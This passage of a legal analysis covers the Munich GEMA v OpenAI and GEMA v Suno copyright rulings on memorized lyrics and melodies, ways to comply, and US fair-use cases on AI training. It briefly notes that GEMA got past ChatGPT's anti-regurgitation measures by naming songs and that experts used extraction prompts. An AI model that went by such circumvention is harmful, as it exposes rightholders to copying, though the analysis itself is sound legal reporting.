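| 2 | OpenAI must disclose its uses of the lyrics and its revenue | €40,000 |
| 3 | OpenAI is liable for all resulting damage, past and future | None set |
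| 4 | GEMA may publish the order in a newspaper at OpenAI's expense | €20,000 |
| 5 | OpenAI must pay €4,620.70 for GEMA's warning letter, plus interest | 110% of the sum |
| 7 | OpenAI bears 80% of the costs and GEMA 20% | 110% of the sum |

### What the bans cover

The court can fine OpenAI up to €250,000 for each breach of either ban, with the money going to the state rather than GEMA. It can also order up to six months' detention, which for a company means detaining a director. GEMA would have to apply for the penalty and prove a breach, and German courts punish only breaches for which the company is at fault. OpenAI might therefore face no penalty if a single chorus gets past a carefully built safeguard.

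The first ban refers to copying "as happened" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it probably reaches further. German courts read an injunction as also covering acts that are the same in essence, since a defendant could otherwise escape it by changing a detail. If GPT-5, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, has memorized "Bochum" in the same way, the ban would probably cover it too, though GEMA would have to prove the memorization again. Klos (2025), who covered the ruling for the trade publication JUVE Patent, read the ban more narrowly, as applying only to the older versions. The court's findings are limited to those versions, and Klos reported that the parties had disagreed at the hearing about whether newer ones also infringe.

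Geography may limit the first ban more than version numbers do. The law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, describes the order as forbidding storage on any infrastructure in Germany. The order doesn't use those words, but German copyright law applies only to acts in Germany. According to LG München I, OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its models on servers at several sites in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany. If OpenAI moved the weights from the German site to Ireland, GEMA would struggle to enforce the first ban and might have to sue in Ireland under the Irish version of the same EU rules. The second ban would still apply, because the answers would still reach users in Germany.

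### Disclosure, publication and fees

The Irish company must account for the period since 14 December 2023 and the US company for the period since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was launched. OpenAI complained that it could not tell "number" from "extent" in GEMA's request. GEMA explained that "extent" includes how much of each lyric OpenAI used, and the judges accepted this. They also took "revenue" to mean the defendants' total revenue, although the order refers to revenue earned from the infringements. GEMA presumably needs that total before the parties can argue about what share of it came from the lyrics.

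OpenAI called the disclosure disproportionate, but the judges saw no reason why it should take exceptional effort. They may have underestimated the work, since OpenAI would have to count the copies of the model on its servers and search its stored chats for nine lyrics that ChatGPT often garbled. The starting date is also a problem, because it falls months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For those months, either OpenAI has nothing to report or the duty extends to an earlier model that GEMA never tested.

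Once the judgment is final, GEMA has six weeks to publish the order as a quarter-page notice on page 3 of the business section of the weekend *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper. The judges justified publication by saying the ruling matters to every author whose work was used to train a model. They also set a security of €20,000 for early enforcement of this item, which is odd because GEMA can't publish until the judgment is final, and it needs no security after that.

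Under the order, GEMA can recover €4,620.70 for its lawyers' letter of November 2024. German lawyers' fees depend on the value of the dispute. GEMA put that value at €600,000, but the judges counted only €480,000 because the part of the letter about personality rights was unjustified. The statutory base fee for that value is €3,539. The court accepted a multiplier of 1.3, which brings the fee to €4,600.70, and added €20 for expenses. The €480,000 is used to calculate legal fees and is not an estimate of the damages.

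### Enforcing the order before the appeal

In Germany, a party that wins at first instance can usually enforce the judgment before it is final by providing security, often a bank guarantee, in case a higher court reverses it. GEMA could enforce either ban by providing security of €200,000.

OpenAI wanted the security to reflect its German revenue. It argued that a ban on copies in the models would force it to stop operating in Germany, and it calculated its lost profit over the about 18 months until the appeal hearing, plus the time the appeal court would take to decide. The judges rejected both the period and the profit figure. OpenAI had told them that training a new model takes six months, so they thought it could limit its loss to those six months. OpenAI had also given its profit only as a flat percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions, without showing what it would save by shutting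 down, and had offered no evidence.

GEMA still has a strong reason to hold back. Under section 717 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a party that enforces a judgment before it is final must compensate the other side if a higher court overturns it, even if the enforcing party was not at fault. The security does not cap this liability. If GEMA enforced the judgment and lost the appeal, it would have to pay damages with its members' money. Those damages could be large, since OpenAI says enforcement would close its German business. There is no public sign that GEMA has taken this risk.

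### Why OpenAI was negligent

Damages, unlike an injunction, require fault, and the judges found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. Anyone who uses protected works must check carefully that they have the right to, and German courts apply this duty strictly.

The judges dated OpenAI's knowledge of memorization to 2021, when researchers reported extracting training text from GPT-2. OpenAI almost certainly knew of that study, because the researchers had asked its parent company to confirm that the extracted passages came from the training data, and one of them worked there when the study was published. The team that extracted text from GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 also informed the company before publishing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so on the judges' view OpenAI was at fault for the whole period the order covers.

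Negligence requires only that a careful company would have foreseen the risk of memorization and acted on it, so OpenAI could be negligent without knowing that its model had memorized "Junge" in particular. It would be hard for OpenAI to deny that it knew of the risk, because it told the court that it takes many measures to stop its models from repeating training text. It could argue that these measures were good enough, but GEMA's lawyers had got past them by asking for the songs by name.

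OpenAI's better argument was that the law was unsettled. The judges agreed that it was, but held that a mistake about the law excuses a defendant only if it had no need to expect that a court might disagree. Facing only the ordinary risk of losing a lawsuit is not an excuse. OpenAI had not even claimed that it took legal advice. The rule is harsh on companies that work with new technology, since the law is nearly always unsettled when they start, but excusing them would be harsher on authors, who would have to let the first users of every new technology copy their work for free until a supreme court ruled.

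### No buy-off, no exemption, no delay

OpenAI asked the court to let it pay GEMA compensation instead of complying with the ban. Section 100 of the Copyright Act allows this if compliance would harm the infringer disproportionately, but only if the infringer acted neither intentionally nor negligently. The court had found OpenAI negligent, so it rejected the request.

OpenAI also argued that the injunction was disproportionate. It said that a few song lyrics were a trivial part of what people do with ChatGPT, while a shutdown in Germany would harm education, research and the economy. This argument has its firmest basis in patent law, where a statute expressly lets a court refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship. The Copyright Act contains such a rule only for claims to have copies destroyed, recalled or handed over. The judges did not decide whether the principle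 applies to copyright injunctions, because they did not think OpenAI had shown any special hardship.

The judges gave several reasons. They said that other companies could go on offering models that do not infringe, but nobody seems to have shown that such models exist. The studies of books suggest that any large model trained on the open web has memorized some famous texts, and at least one of OpenAI's competitors has probably memorized "Atemlos". The judges' point that OpenAI could take a licence is stronger. GEMA holds the AI rights in all nine lyrics, so one contract would end the infringement without switching anything off. The judges also rejected the argument that the lyrics were already free to read online, because one person's unlicensed use does not entitle another to do the same.

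The remaining request was for at least six months to adapt. German courts sometimes grant such a period (*Aufbrauchfrist*) when an immediate ban would be unreasonably hard on the defendant. Here the judges noted that OpenAI had known about the infringements at least since GEMA's warning letter, more than a year before the judgment, and could have trained a new model in half that time.

This assumes that the new model would not have memorized the lyrics too. OpenAI insisted that nobody can completely prevent a model from generating training text. That may well be true of training text in general, but the ban concerns nine lyrics that GEMA had named. OpenAI could have searched its training data for them and removed what it found.

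### How German law calculates the damages

Once GEMA has the disclosure, it can negotiate or sue for a specific sum. Section 97 of the Copyright Act offers three ways of calculating it, and the claimant may choose whichever gives the best result but may not add them together:

- the claimant's actual loss, including lost profit
- the profit that the infringer made from the infringement
- the fee that reasonable parties would have agreed for a licence

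The figures in this example are invented. Suppose ChatGPT gave ten billion answers, two million of which showed users in Germany protected parts of the nine lyrics, and OpenAI made a profit of €100 million on all ten billion. Suppose also that a lawful lyrics website pays one cent each time it displays a lyric, that one in ten of those users would otherwise have visited such a site, and that a licence to keep one lyric in a model costs €5,000.

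| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | 200,000 lost visits × €0.01 | €2,000 |
| Infringer's profit | 0.02% of €100 million | €20,000 |
| Licence fee | 2 million displays × €0.01, plus 9 × €5,000 | €65,000 |

GEMA would choose the licence fee. Claimants in copyright cases often do, since they need not prove lost sales. But the fee gives infringers little reason to ask permission first, because they pay only what a licensed user would have paid. German courts recognised this problem long ago in cases about unlicensed public performances of music, and let GEMA charge double its normal rate to cover the cost of finding offenders. Whether GEMA could claim the double rate for a chatbot is untested.

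The result depends heavily on how one measures the lyrics' contribution. The table uses their share of the answers, but GEMA could reply that they contribute more than that, because people subscribe to a chatbot for its ability to answer almost anything. If a court attributed 0.5% of the profit to the lyrics, the second method would give €500,000. GEMA's 30% rate for AI music services would be of little use here, because GEMA told the court that the rate does not apply to these lyrics.

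Even the higher figure would be small for OpenAI, and Klos expected the commercial impact to be manageable. The ban on copies in the weights is the expensive part of the order, because OpenAI cannot comply simply by paying for past use.

### Five ways to comply

The judges told OpenAI what to stop doing but let the company choose how. The law firm Bird & Bird's guide to the judgment, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, suggests combining internal guidelines, filters, licences and retraining. These measures are not interchangeable, because guidelines and filters affect only what users see.

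| Option | Ban on copies in the weights | Ban on lyrics in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Licence from GEMA | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Retraining without the lyrics | Satisfied if the new model has not memorized them and the old weights are gone | Satisfied, unless the chatbot fetches the lyrics from the web |
| Unlearning | Satisfied only if nobody can recover the text | Probably satisfied |
| Output filter | Not satisfied | Satisfied as far as the filter catches altered lyrics |
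| Withdrawing the model | Satisfied once no copy remains in Germany | Satisfied for that model |

**Licence.** Both bans apply only to use without GEMA's consent, so OpenAI could comply immediately by taking a licence, without any new technology. Klos thought OpenAI would probably have to accept one if the ruling stands. A German collecting society must license on reasonable terms, and a user who disputes its price can pay the part it accepts, deposit the rest and start using the works before the dispute is resolved. OpenAI would still have to provide the full sum that GEMA asks for. A licence for nine songs would also not protect OpenAI from claims by other authors who prove memorization.

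GEMA proposed training a new model on data from which OpenAI had effectively removed duplicates. Research supports this up to a point. Repetition is one of the main causes of memorization, so removing duplicates should reduce it.

Removing duplicates may still fail for famous songs, because a model can also learn a passage from quotations, as Phi 4 apparently did. A chorus appears in reviews, forum posts and fan pages with different punctuation and occasional wrong words, so software that looks for identical pages will miss most of these copies. For nine known lyrics, a developer would do better to search the training data for their lines and delete every passage that contains them. This gets harder as songs are added, and it is impossible for works that no one has named. A developer would also have to delete the old weights, because training a new model doesn't remove the copies in GPT-4o.

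**Unlearning** means altering a finished model so that it loses a particular text, without retraining it from scratch. It would be the ideal way to comply with the first ban, but OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to do it. OpenAI also said that it repeatedly adjusts the weights after training to prevent unwanted answers. It can therefore evidently change what a model tends to produce, but removing a text so thoroughly that nobody can recover it is much harder.

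The evidence mostly supports OpenAI here. Huang, Yang and Potts tested several unlearning methods and found that they often left the memorized text recoverable while making the model worse in general. *ParaPO* trained a small Llama model to prefer paraphrases to the passages it had memorized. This reduced copying in creative writing by about a quarter, whereas the unlearning methods tested for comparison barely helped with texts they hadn't targeted. Users would welcome that reduction, but a judge who has forbidden a copy will want to know whether the model still contains it.

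The judges wrote that a copy can exist even if perceiving it requires full access to the model's parameters. Under that standard, a developer might remain in breach if its model does not output the lyrics of "Männer" when asked but still assigns them an unusually high probability. The court set no threshold below which a lyric counts as removed, so a developer that tried unlearning in good faith could not be sure when to stop.

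An **output filter** compares each answer with a list of protected texts and blocks a match before the user sees it. It is the cheapest technical option, but developers' safeguards vary widely. In the Harry Potter test of commercial models, GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of the book. A refusal may come from the model's training rather than a separate filter.

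The wording of the second ban makes it hard to decide how much matching text should trigger a filter. The ban covers parts of lyrics and altered versions, and the court found infringement in 15 words of "Männer". A filter triggered only by 50 matching tokens would let that passage through, while one triggered by five matching words would block a good deal of ordinary German. A developer can tune the settings song by song for nine lyrics, but could hardly do so for GEMA's whole repertoire.

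Even a perfect filter leaves the copy in the weights, so it cannot satisfy the first ban. It also makes violations of that ban harder to detect. GEMA proved memorization by asking ChatGPT for the songs. If a filter blocks every such answer, GEMA can no longer tell from outside whether a new model contains "Über den Wolken". It would need access to token probabilities or the weights, or a court order requiring OpenAI to explain what it had done.

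**Withdrawal.** A company that keeps a model's weights to itself is certain to comply if it switches the model off and removes the weights from its German servers. But withdrawing a model does not end a lawsuit. OpenAI had taken GPT-4 out of ChatGPT in Germany more than six months before the judgment, and the court still banned the copying in it. Under German law, one infringement creates a presumption that the infringer will infringe again. Only a formal promise to stop, without conditions or time limit and backed by a penalty, removes that presumption, and OpenAI had not given one.

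A developer that wanted to comply without a licence would therefore need at least two of these measures. It could release a new model trained without the lyrics, delete the old one, and keep a filter for songs that the chatbot finds on the web. Training a new model only to remove nine lyrics would be enormously expensive, but OpenAI regularly replaces its models, so the realistic burden is cleaning the training data for the next one.

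### The appeal and OpenAI's response

OpenAI said on the day of the ruling that it disagreed and was considering its next steps. Its statement, which Klos quotes, said that the ruling covered only a small number of songs and would not affect its German users, private or commercial. OpenAI had told the judges that a ban on copies in the models would force it to stop operating in Germany. Both claims can be true while nobody enforces the ban, but the public statement will not help OpenAI if it repeats the shutdown argument on appeal.

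OpenAI filed the appeal in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court (6 U 3662/25 e). In early indications of its grounds, OpenAI focused on the finding that its models are a copy of training data, and emphasized what that finding means for Germany and the EU as well as for the company, Preiss and Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*.

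The focus makes sense given OpenAI's options for compliance. Overturning only the finding about the weights would remove the first ban, and OpenAI could comply with the rest by using a good filter. If it overturned only the finding about the answers, it would still have to retrain its models or take a licence.

OpenAI has announced no change to its models in response to the judgment. The Wolters Kluwer blog post reported that ChatGPT had stopped giving out the nine lyrics. That suggests some progress towards obeying the second ban, but it is not evidence about the first. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, and no decision had become public by early December. If OpenAI was right to estimate about 18 months from judgment to appeal hearing, the hearing will take place around May 2027.

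## The same court a year on: GEMA v Suno

While OpenAI's appeal was awaiting a hearing, the same chamber of the Munich court decided GEMA's second AI case, against Suno, a US company whose software turns a short request into a finished song. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) dates the claim to 21 January 2025, ten weeks after GEMA sued OpenAI. GEMA won most of the claim on 31 July 2026 (case 42 O 763/25). The judges applied much of their earlier reasoning to melodies. They also ruled on training that took place in the United States, and held that offering the model in Germany was an infringement in its own right.

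### Six songs and a music generator

GEMA sued Suno over the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and over the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". It had already sued OpenAI over the lyrics of "Atemlos", but this time it claimed no rights in lyrics. It also claimed none in particular recordings, so a generated song could infringe even if it sounded nothing like the original singer.

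LG München I (2026) explained that the two disputed versions of the generator, 3.5 and 4, combine a transformer with a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns from recordings to which engineers have added random noise. It estimates how much of the signal is noise, subtracts part of that noise and repeats until hardly any is left. For training, software cuts each recording into segments of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and encodes each segment's features, such as loudness and timbre, as a token. The encoding is designed to discard fine detail. At one token per segment, a three-minute song becomes 3,600 to 18,000 tokens.

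Suno trained the model in the United States on millions of complete recordings and did not dispute that these included the six songs. It copied the recordings from YouTube. Anyone can play a song there for free, but YouTube hides the address where the file is stored and keeps changing the algorithm that generates it. Suno got around this protection, known as the rolling cipher. It stores the finished model for its German customers on servers in Germany, because nearby servers respond faster.

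### Rights and originality

GEMA again relied on special agreements with the rightholders, which Suno challenged in detail. The composer of "Daddy Cool" had died, so his daughter and his former manager signed on his behalf under a power of attorney. The court heard the manager as a witness and accepted that the composer had written the music alone and had intended the power of attorney to remain valid after his death. Only two of the three authors of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" had signed. Under German law, co-authors can grant exclusive rights only together, but each can sue alone to stop an infringement. These two had authorised GEMA to sue on their behalf.

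Suno also denied that any of the six pieces was original enough for copyright. The judges disagreed after playing them all in court. Suno's own expert had found at least a little originality in every piece except "Rasputin", part of whose verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song. The judges protected "Rasputin" for the way it joins that material to a new chorus. The ban covers the songs "in whole or in part", but a generated tune that shared only the folk melody with "Rasputin" should not infringe.

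### How GEMA tested the generator

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a style, such as "Disco, late 70s" for "Rasputin". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. For each song, they entered the same prompt repeatedly and then chose for the court the recording that showed the copying most plainly.

Suno complained that GEMA had entered thousands of prompts over several months. The judges found that GEMA had entered 3,779, but that only 338 concerned these songs. The generator makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had up to 676 to choose from. The last column of the table illustrates the chance of getting at least one recording as close to the original as the one GEMA filed, assuming that one in a hundred recordings is that close.

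| Song | Prompts | Recordings | Chance of at least one close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 97% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 92% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 25% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 21% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 15% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 8 | 8% |

### Did the lyrics dictate the music?

Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results by entering complete lyrics. It said a complete lyric determines the syllable count, stresses and pauses, and therefore the rhythm and the outline of the melody. Suno added that its terms of use forbid entering other people's lyrics and that customers do not normally do so. GEMA cited forum posts and social media as evidence that they do.

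The judges called the prompts simple and open. They accepted that a melody has to fit its words, with stressed syllables usually falling on strong beats. But a lyric does not determine the pitches, chords, key or tempo, and composers can set the same words to completely different tunes. The words of "Amazing Grace", for example, fit the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun". Suno's terms of use did not affect what the model contained.

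This is a good answer because GEMA claimed only the music. Unlike a lyric pasted into ChatGPT, a lyric pasted into Suno's generator contains none of the protected material. It does identify exactly which song to imitate, and the judges may have underestimated how much musical phrasing a lyric suggests. This effect on phrasing might explain why a generated song breaks its lines in the same places as the original, but not why it has the same notes.

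The judges also cited research on Suno's software. *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025) replaced the lyrics of songs with nonsense that kept their sounds, rhymes and cadence, and Suno's model still produced music very close to the originals. The model probably learned the famous tunes from the recordings, since it kept producing them when many other tunes would suit the same pattern of syllables, though Suno could read the result as support for its claim that the sound of a text shapes the tune.

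### The selected recordings

On the selection, the judges reasoned that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the model, because the input and the weights stay the same and so do the probabilities. They did not object to GEMA submitting one recording per song, because a model can have memorized a song without producing it in the same form every time.

The judges were right that repetition does not steer the model, but they did not address the effect of picking the closest match from many recordings. This matters more for music than for text. Chance cannot reproduce a 25-word chorus word for word, but melodic similarity is a matter of degree, and two disco songs with the same words may share some melodic phrases by coincidence. The closest of 352 recordings of "Atemlos" is therefore weaker evidence than the closest of eight recordings of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said its other prompts had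 also produced infringing songs, which would largely remove the problem, but the judges did not say how many of them had.

The judges ruled out coincidence, which Suno had not suggested, because the pieces were long and complex and matched the originals extensively. The sentence in the judgment that says this refers to the reproduction of the "lyrics", but GEMA had typed those in itself, so the sentence was apparently left over from the OpenAI judgment.

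A comparison with a song the model had not seen, as researchers make for text, would have been better evidence. Either side could have entered the lyrics of a song released after Suno trained the model and checked how close the best of 352 recordings came to the real tune. Suno asked for a court-appointed expert to examine whether the songs were in the model, but the judges refused because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the recordings and had not engaged sufficiently with GEMA's studies.

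### A clearer definition of memorization

In the OpenAI judgment, the court said that a memorizing model takes in its training data "completely", which was hard to reconcile with four songs that ChatGPT had recited only in part. In GEMA v Suno, the judges explained that "completely" does not mean a model must take in a whole song, or take it in exactly. A model has memorized a song if it has taken in at least part of the song's content, rather than only information such as patterns and correlations. The judges did not present this as a correction, but it removes one of the weaker points of the earlier judgment and brings their definition of memorization closer to Cooper and Grimmelmann's.

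The new definition also suits music, because a generator will not reproduce a recording exactly if training discarded the fine detail. The judges noted that researchers do not expect exact reproduction. For images, researchers accept a very small difference between pixels, and for music they combine automatic scores for melody, rhythm and harmony with human listeners' ratings.

Suno conceded that memorization is a state of the model, which OpenAI had disputed, but argued that similar outputs do not prove such a state. It also said that its weights have too little room to store even 1% of the training data. The judges thought this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model contained all of that data. The figure also hardly helps Suno, because 1% of just one million recordings is 10,000 songs.

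The judges largely repeated their reasoning from the OpenAI case on whether a memorized song is legally a copy, including the comparisons with MP3 and JPEG files and the EU ruling on the taste of a cheese. Suno objected that no device plays parameters. The judges replied that Suno's own generator makes the songs audible, and that listeners need to perceive the song, not each parameter. The MP3 comparison fits this case better than the OpenAI case in one respect. A generated song is more like a cover version than a compressed recording, but a cover version also reproduces the composition, which is all GEMA claimed.

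Suno argued that a copy requires a stored state that yields the same result every time. The judges said that the legal definition of a copy doesn't depend on how probable or repeatable an output is, and that these factors can at most affect the factual finding that a model has memorized a song. On this view, an argument about reliability on appeal would concern that finding, not the definition. The judges gave developers no figure for how reliably a model must reproduce a song before the court treats it as memorized.

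### Training in the United States

GEMA added a claim about the training itself to its case against Suno on 21 October 2025, three weeks before it won against OpenAI. Suno replied that a German court should not judge acts that took place entirely in America. The location of the training had also been the obstacle to Getty's training claim in London.

The Munich court based its jurisdiction on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act. Under that section, a society's infringement claims go to the court where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. If several courts qualify, the society may bring all its claims against the same infringer in one of them. Suno's service was available in Munich, so the court could hear the German claims, and it held that GEMA could add the American ones.

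The explanatory notes of 1962 suggest that the legislature was thinking of smaller cases, such as a promoter who travels from town to town and plays unlicensed music in each. The judges saw nothing in the wording that limits the rule to promoters or requires every infringement to have happened in Germany. They also applied the principle, generally followed by German courts, that rules on which local court is responsible also determine whether Germany has jurisdiction at all.

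They also argued that international law strictly limits only the enforcement of judgments to a state's own territory. A court needs a genuine link between the case and its country to decide it. They found that link in the protection of collecting societies, and added that GEMA is based in Germany, represents mostly German authors in this case and brought closely connected claims about both countries.

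This is the boldest step in the judgment and probably an attractive target for an appeal. A rule written so that a collecting society would not have to sue in several German courts now lets it challenge training in the United States. But only collecting societies can use section 131, so a songwriter or publisher suing alone would need another basis. Germany also cannot enforce the ban in the United States without that country's consent.

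Having accepted the claim, the judges applied US copyright law to the American training and rejected Suno's fair-use defence.

### Offering the model and playing its songs

The court found four kinds of infringement, two more than GEMA had claimed against OpenAI.

| Act | OpenAI, November 2025 | Suno, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying works for training | Not claimed | Infringement in the United States |
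| Keeping memorized works in the model | Infringement in Germany | Infringement in Germany |
| Offering the model to the public | Not claimed separately | Communication to the public |
| Producing outputs | Reproduction and making available | Reproduction and communication to the public |

GEMA's main argument about the offer was that Suno made the songs available to the public by giving users permanent access to a model that contains them. Suno answered that it never offers any particular song, and that a user could get one only with a lot of prompting and some luck. The judges rejected the making-available claim but accepted GEMA's fallback claim under the wider right of communication to the public. The German Copyright Act lists only examples of this right, and courts recognise an unnamed right for whatever the InfoSoc Directive protects but the list leaves out.

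The judges drew the same distinction for the generated songs, although the law firm CMS describes those as infringing the right of making available. This departs from the OpenAI judgment, where the court held that ChatGPT's answers did make the lyrics available. The newer result is more consistent with the idea that people must be able to obtain a work when they choose, which is doubtful if the software produces something different each time. The change made little practical difference to GEMA, because the court banned the conduct anyway. But OpenAI may well ask on appeal why the right should cover a chatbot that garbles lyrics but not a generator that varies melodies.

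The holding on the offer has larger consequences. Suno could not escape it by moving its German servers abroad, because the ban on communication to the public applies to any service offered in Germany. It is less clear whether the holding would still apply if a filter stopped users from ever getting "Forever Young" out of the model. Suno said it had introduced filters that reliably stop users from entering protected lyrics, while GEMA said the filters did not exist when it sued.

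Suno also denied responsibility for the recordings, arguing that GEMA had created them through its prompts and that Suno was only a platform for what users make. It added that a recording reaches nobody else unless the user publishes it, because people can open an unpublished recording only through its direct link. The court held Suno liable for reproducing recognizable adaptations and communicating them to the public. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* emphasizes, as commentators did after the OpenAI ruling, that relatively simple prompts were enough to produce the infringing output.

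Suno's argument about the audience was stronger than OpenAI's would have been. A user who pastes in all the words of "Big in Japan" and asks for 1980s synth pop has a fair idea of what Suno may produce, and may be the only person to hear that version. GEMA replied that anyone can register and make the same request, and that the service had more than a million paying subscribers.

### Text and data mining, and the files from YouTube

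Suno, like OpenAI, relied on the exception for text and data mining, and the judges again held that it does not cover songs that remain in the weights. They could now cite the Hamburg appeal ruling in Kneschke's case to support their view that the exception applies to AI training in general.

The judges also repeated, in equally ambiguous wording, that the exception does not cover training on protected works if current technology cannot prevent memorization. Suno objected that this was an unjustified restriction under constitutional law, but the judges disagreed.

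One of Suno's new arguments relied on the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright and to publish a summary of their training data. Suno inferred that a developer who does this needs no licence. The judges replied that the Act refers to the copyright directive without changing it, and that the summary is meant to help rightholders enforce their rights. They also quoted the EU's code of practice for these developers, which states that following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

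The exception also requires the developer to have lawful access to the work, a condition that played no part in the OpenAI ruling. The Freelance reports that the court found Suno had no such access because it had bypassed YouTube's download protection. Suno had argued, in connection with US law, that this protection, a rolling cipher, controls copying and not access, since anyone may watch the videos. That describes the technology fairly, but accepting the argument here would make the condition nearly meaningless for streaming services, where listening is easy and the protection is meant to prevent downloading.

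For developers in Europe, this finding could matter more than the one on memorization. The memorization argument does not apply to most songs, because they leave no recoverable trace in a model. A developer without lawful access loses the exception for every file it took, including the copies it made to assemble its data, even if no one had opted out. Advocate General Szpunar later proposed to exclude material from obviously illegal sources. Suno's source was an ordinary, legal website, and the problem was how Suno took the files.

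### The order

The court banned each of the four infringements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for every breach. GEMA can enforce each ban before the judgment is final if it provides security of €150,000. Suno must also disclose its uses of the songs and its revenue. This duty covers acts in Germany since 1 July 2023, the month Suno released a test version of its model. The court set no starting date for disclosure about the training in the United States.

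Suno is also liable for damages for some of the six songs, in an amount still to be set. Judging from the exhibit numbers, the orders on damages and disclosure leave out "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". GEMA had not asked for either remedy for those two songs, whose third author had not signed. For "Mambo No. 5", all the orders cover only the chorus.

As in the OpenAI case, GEMA may publish the order in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at the defendant's expense. It also recovers €5,049.70 for its warning letter. Suno pays all the costs this time, even though the judges dismissed the making-available claim.

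### Reactions and a possible appeal

Tobias Holzmüller, GEMA's chief executive, called the ruling "a verdict of global significance", according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). GEMA's statement, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, said it confirmed that AI providers need a paid licence for GEMA's repertoire. That goes slightly beyond the judgment, which deals with six songs that a model had memorized and with files taken in a particular way. RAUE, the law firm that represented GEMA, described the judgment as the first by a European court on copyrighted music in generative AI.

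Suno said it disagreed with the ruling and would consider all its options, including an appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. A losing party normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full written judgment. There was no public sign by early December 2026 that Suno had appealed, but German courts do not routinely announce appeals.

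## How US courts have judged AI training

When the Munich court rejected Suno's fair-use defence in July 2026, no American court had ruled on Suno's training. American rulings on other companies' training have been mixed. In June 2025, two judges in California accepted, on the evidence they had, that training language models on books was fair use. In September 2026, a federal appeals court held that training a legal search engine on a competitor's material was not fair use. The two disputes closest to GEMA's, one over song lyrics and one against OpenAI, had produced no public decision on fair use by early December 2026.

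### Four factors and no fixed list

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lets people use a work without permission or payment if the use is fair. It gives examples such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, but any kind of use can qualify. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones
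- how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part is
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Courts have no formula for combining the four fair use factors, but the first and fourth usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it adds something new with a different purpose or character. The Supreme Court adopted this idea in 1994, in a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". In 2023 it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Although the portrait had its own style, the licensed use served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from. AI companies often cite the parody case and rightholders the Warhol case.

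A German judge can excuse copying only under a closed list of exceptions. Once the Munich judges had decided that memorized lyrics fell outside all of them, ChatGPT's usefulness could not make the copies lawful. An American judge can take usefulness into account and can excuse a technology that no legislature has considered. The disadvantage is that nobody knows whether the copying is lawful until a judge has weighed the evidence, and the next judge may weigh it differently.

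The finding that the model contained a copy nearly decided the case in Munich, but a US judge who made the same finding would still have to decide whether making and keeping the copy was fair use.

### Bartz v Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a central library and trained its models on some of them. Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued.

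On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each of Anthropic's uses of the books. He found that training was fair use because it was exceedingly transformative, and that scanning the purchased books was fair use because each file replaced a paper copy. Keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, and using some of them for training did not excuse the piracy.

The case is especially useful to compare with Munich because of how Alsup treated memorization. The authors said that each model retained compressed copies of their books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. Alsup assumed this was true without deciding the question, and still found the training to be fair use. The authors had not alleged that any infringing copy ever reached a user, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and the public to prevent that. Alsup compared the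 model to a person who memorizes the classics and then writes in a blend of their styles. He added that the case would have been different if users had seen infringing text.

So Judge Alsup assumed roughly what GEMA had to prove, and the company still won on training. He thought an effective filter helped make the training fair, but under the Munich ruling the same filter doesn't change whether the copy in the weights infringes.

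The claims over the pirated library would have gone to trial. US law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages without proving any loss, from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 480,000 books that eventually qualified, the total would be between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) describes this sum as a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure. The payment concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, and the settlement left open claims about Claude's answers.

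### Kadrey v Meta

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Alsup had treated such downloads as a separate use, but Chhabria judged them by their eventual purpose of training, which he too found highly transformative.

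There was very little evidence that the model copied the authors' books. Even with prompts designed to extract training text, experts obtained no more than about 50 words from any of them. The later study of 200 books similarly found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized hardly any of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, though it had memorized much more of the first Harry Potter novel. J. K. Rowling was not among the claimants.

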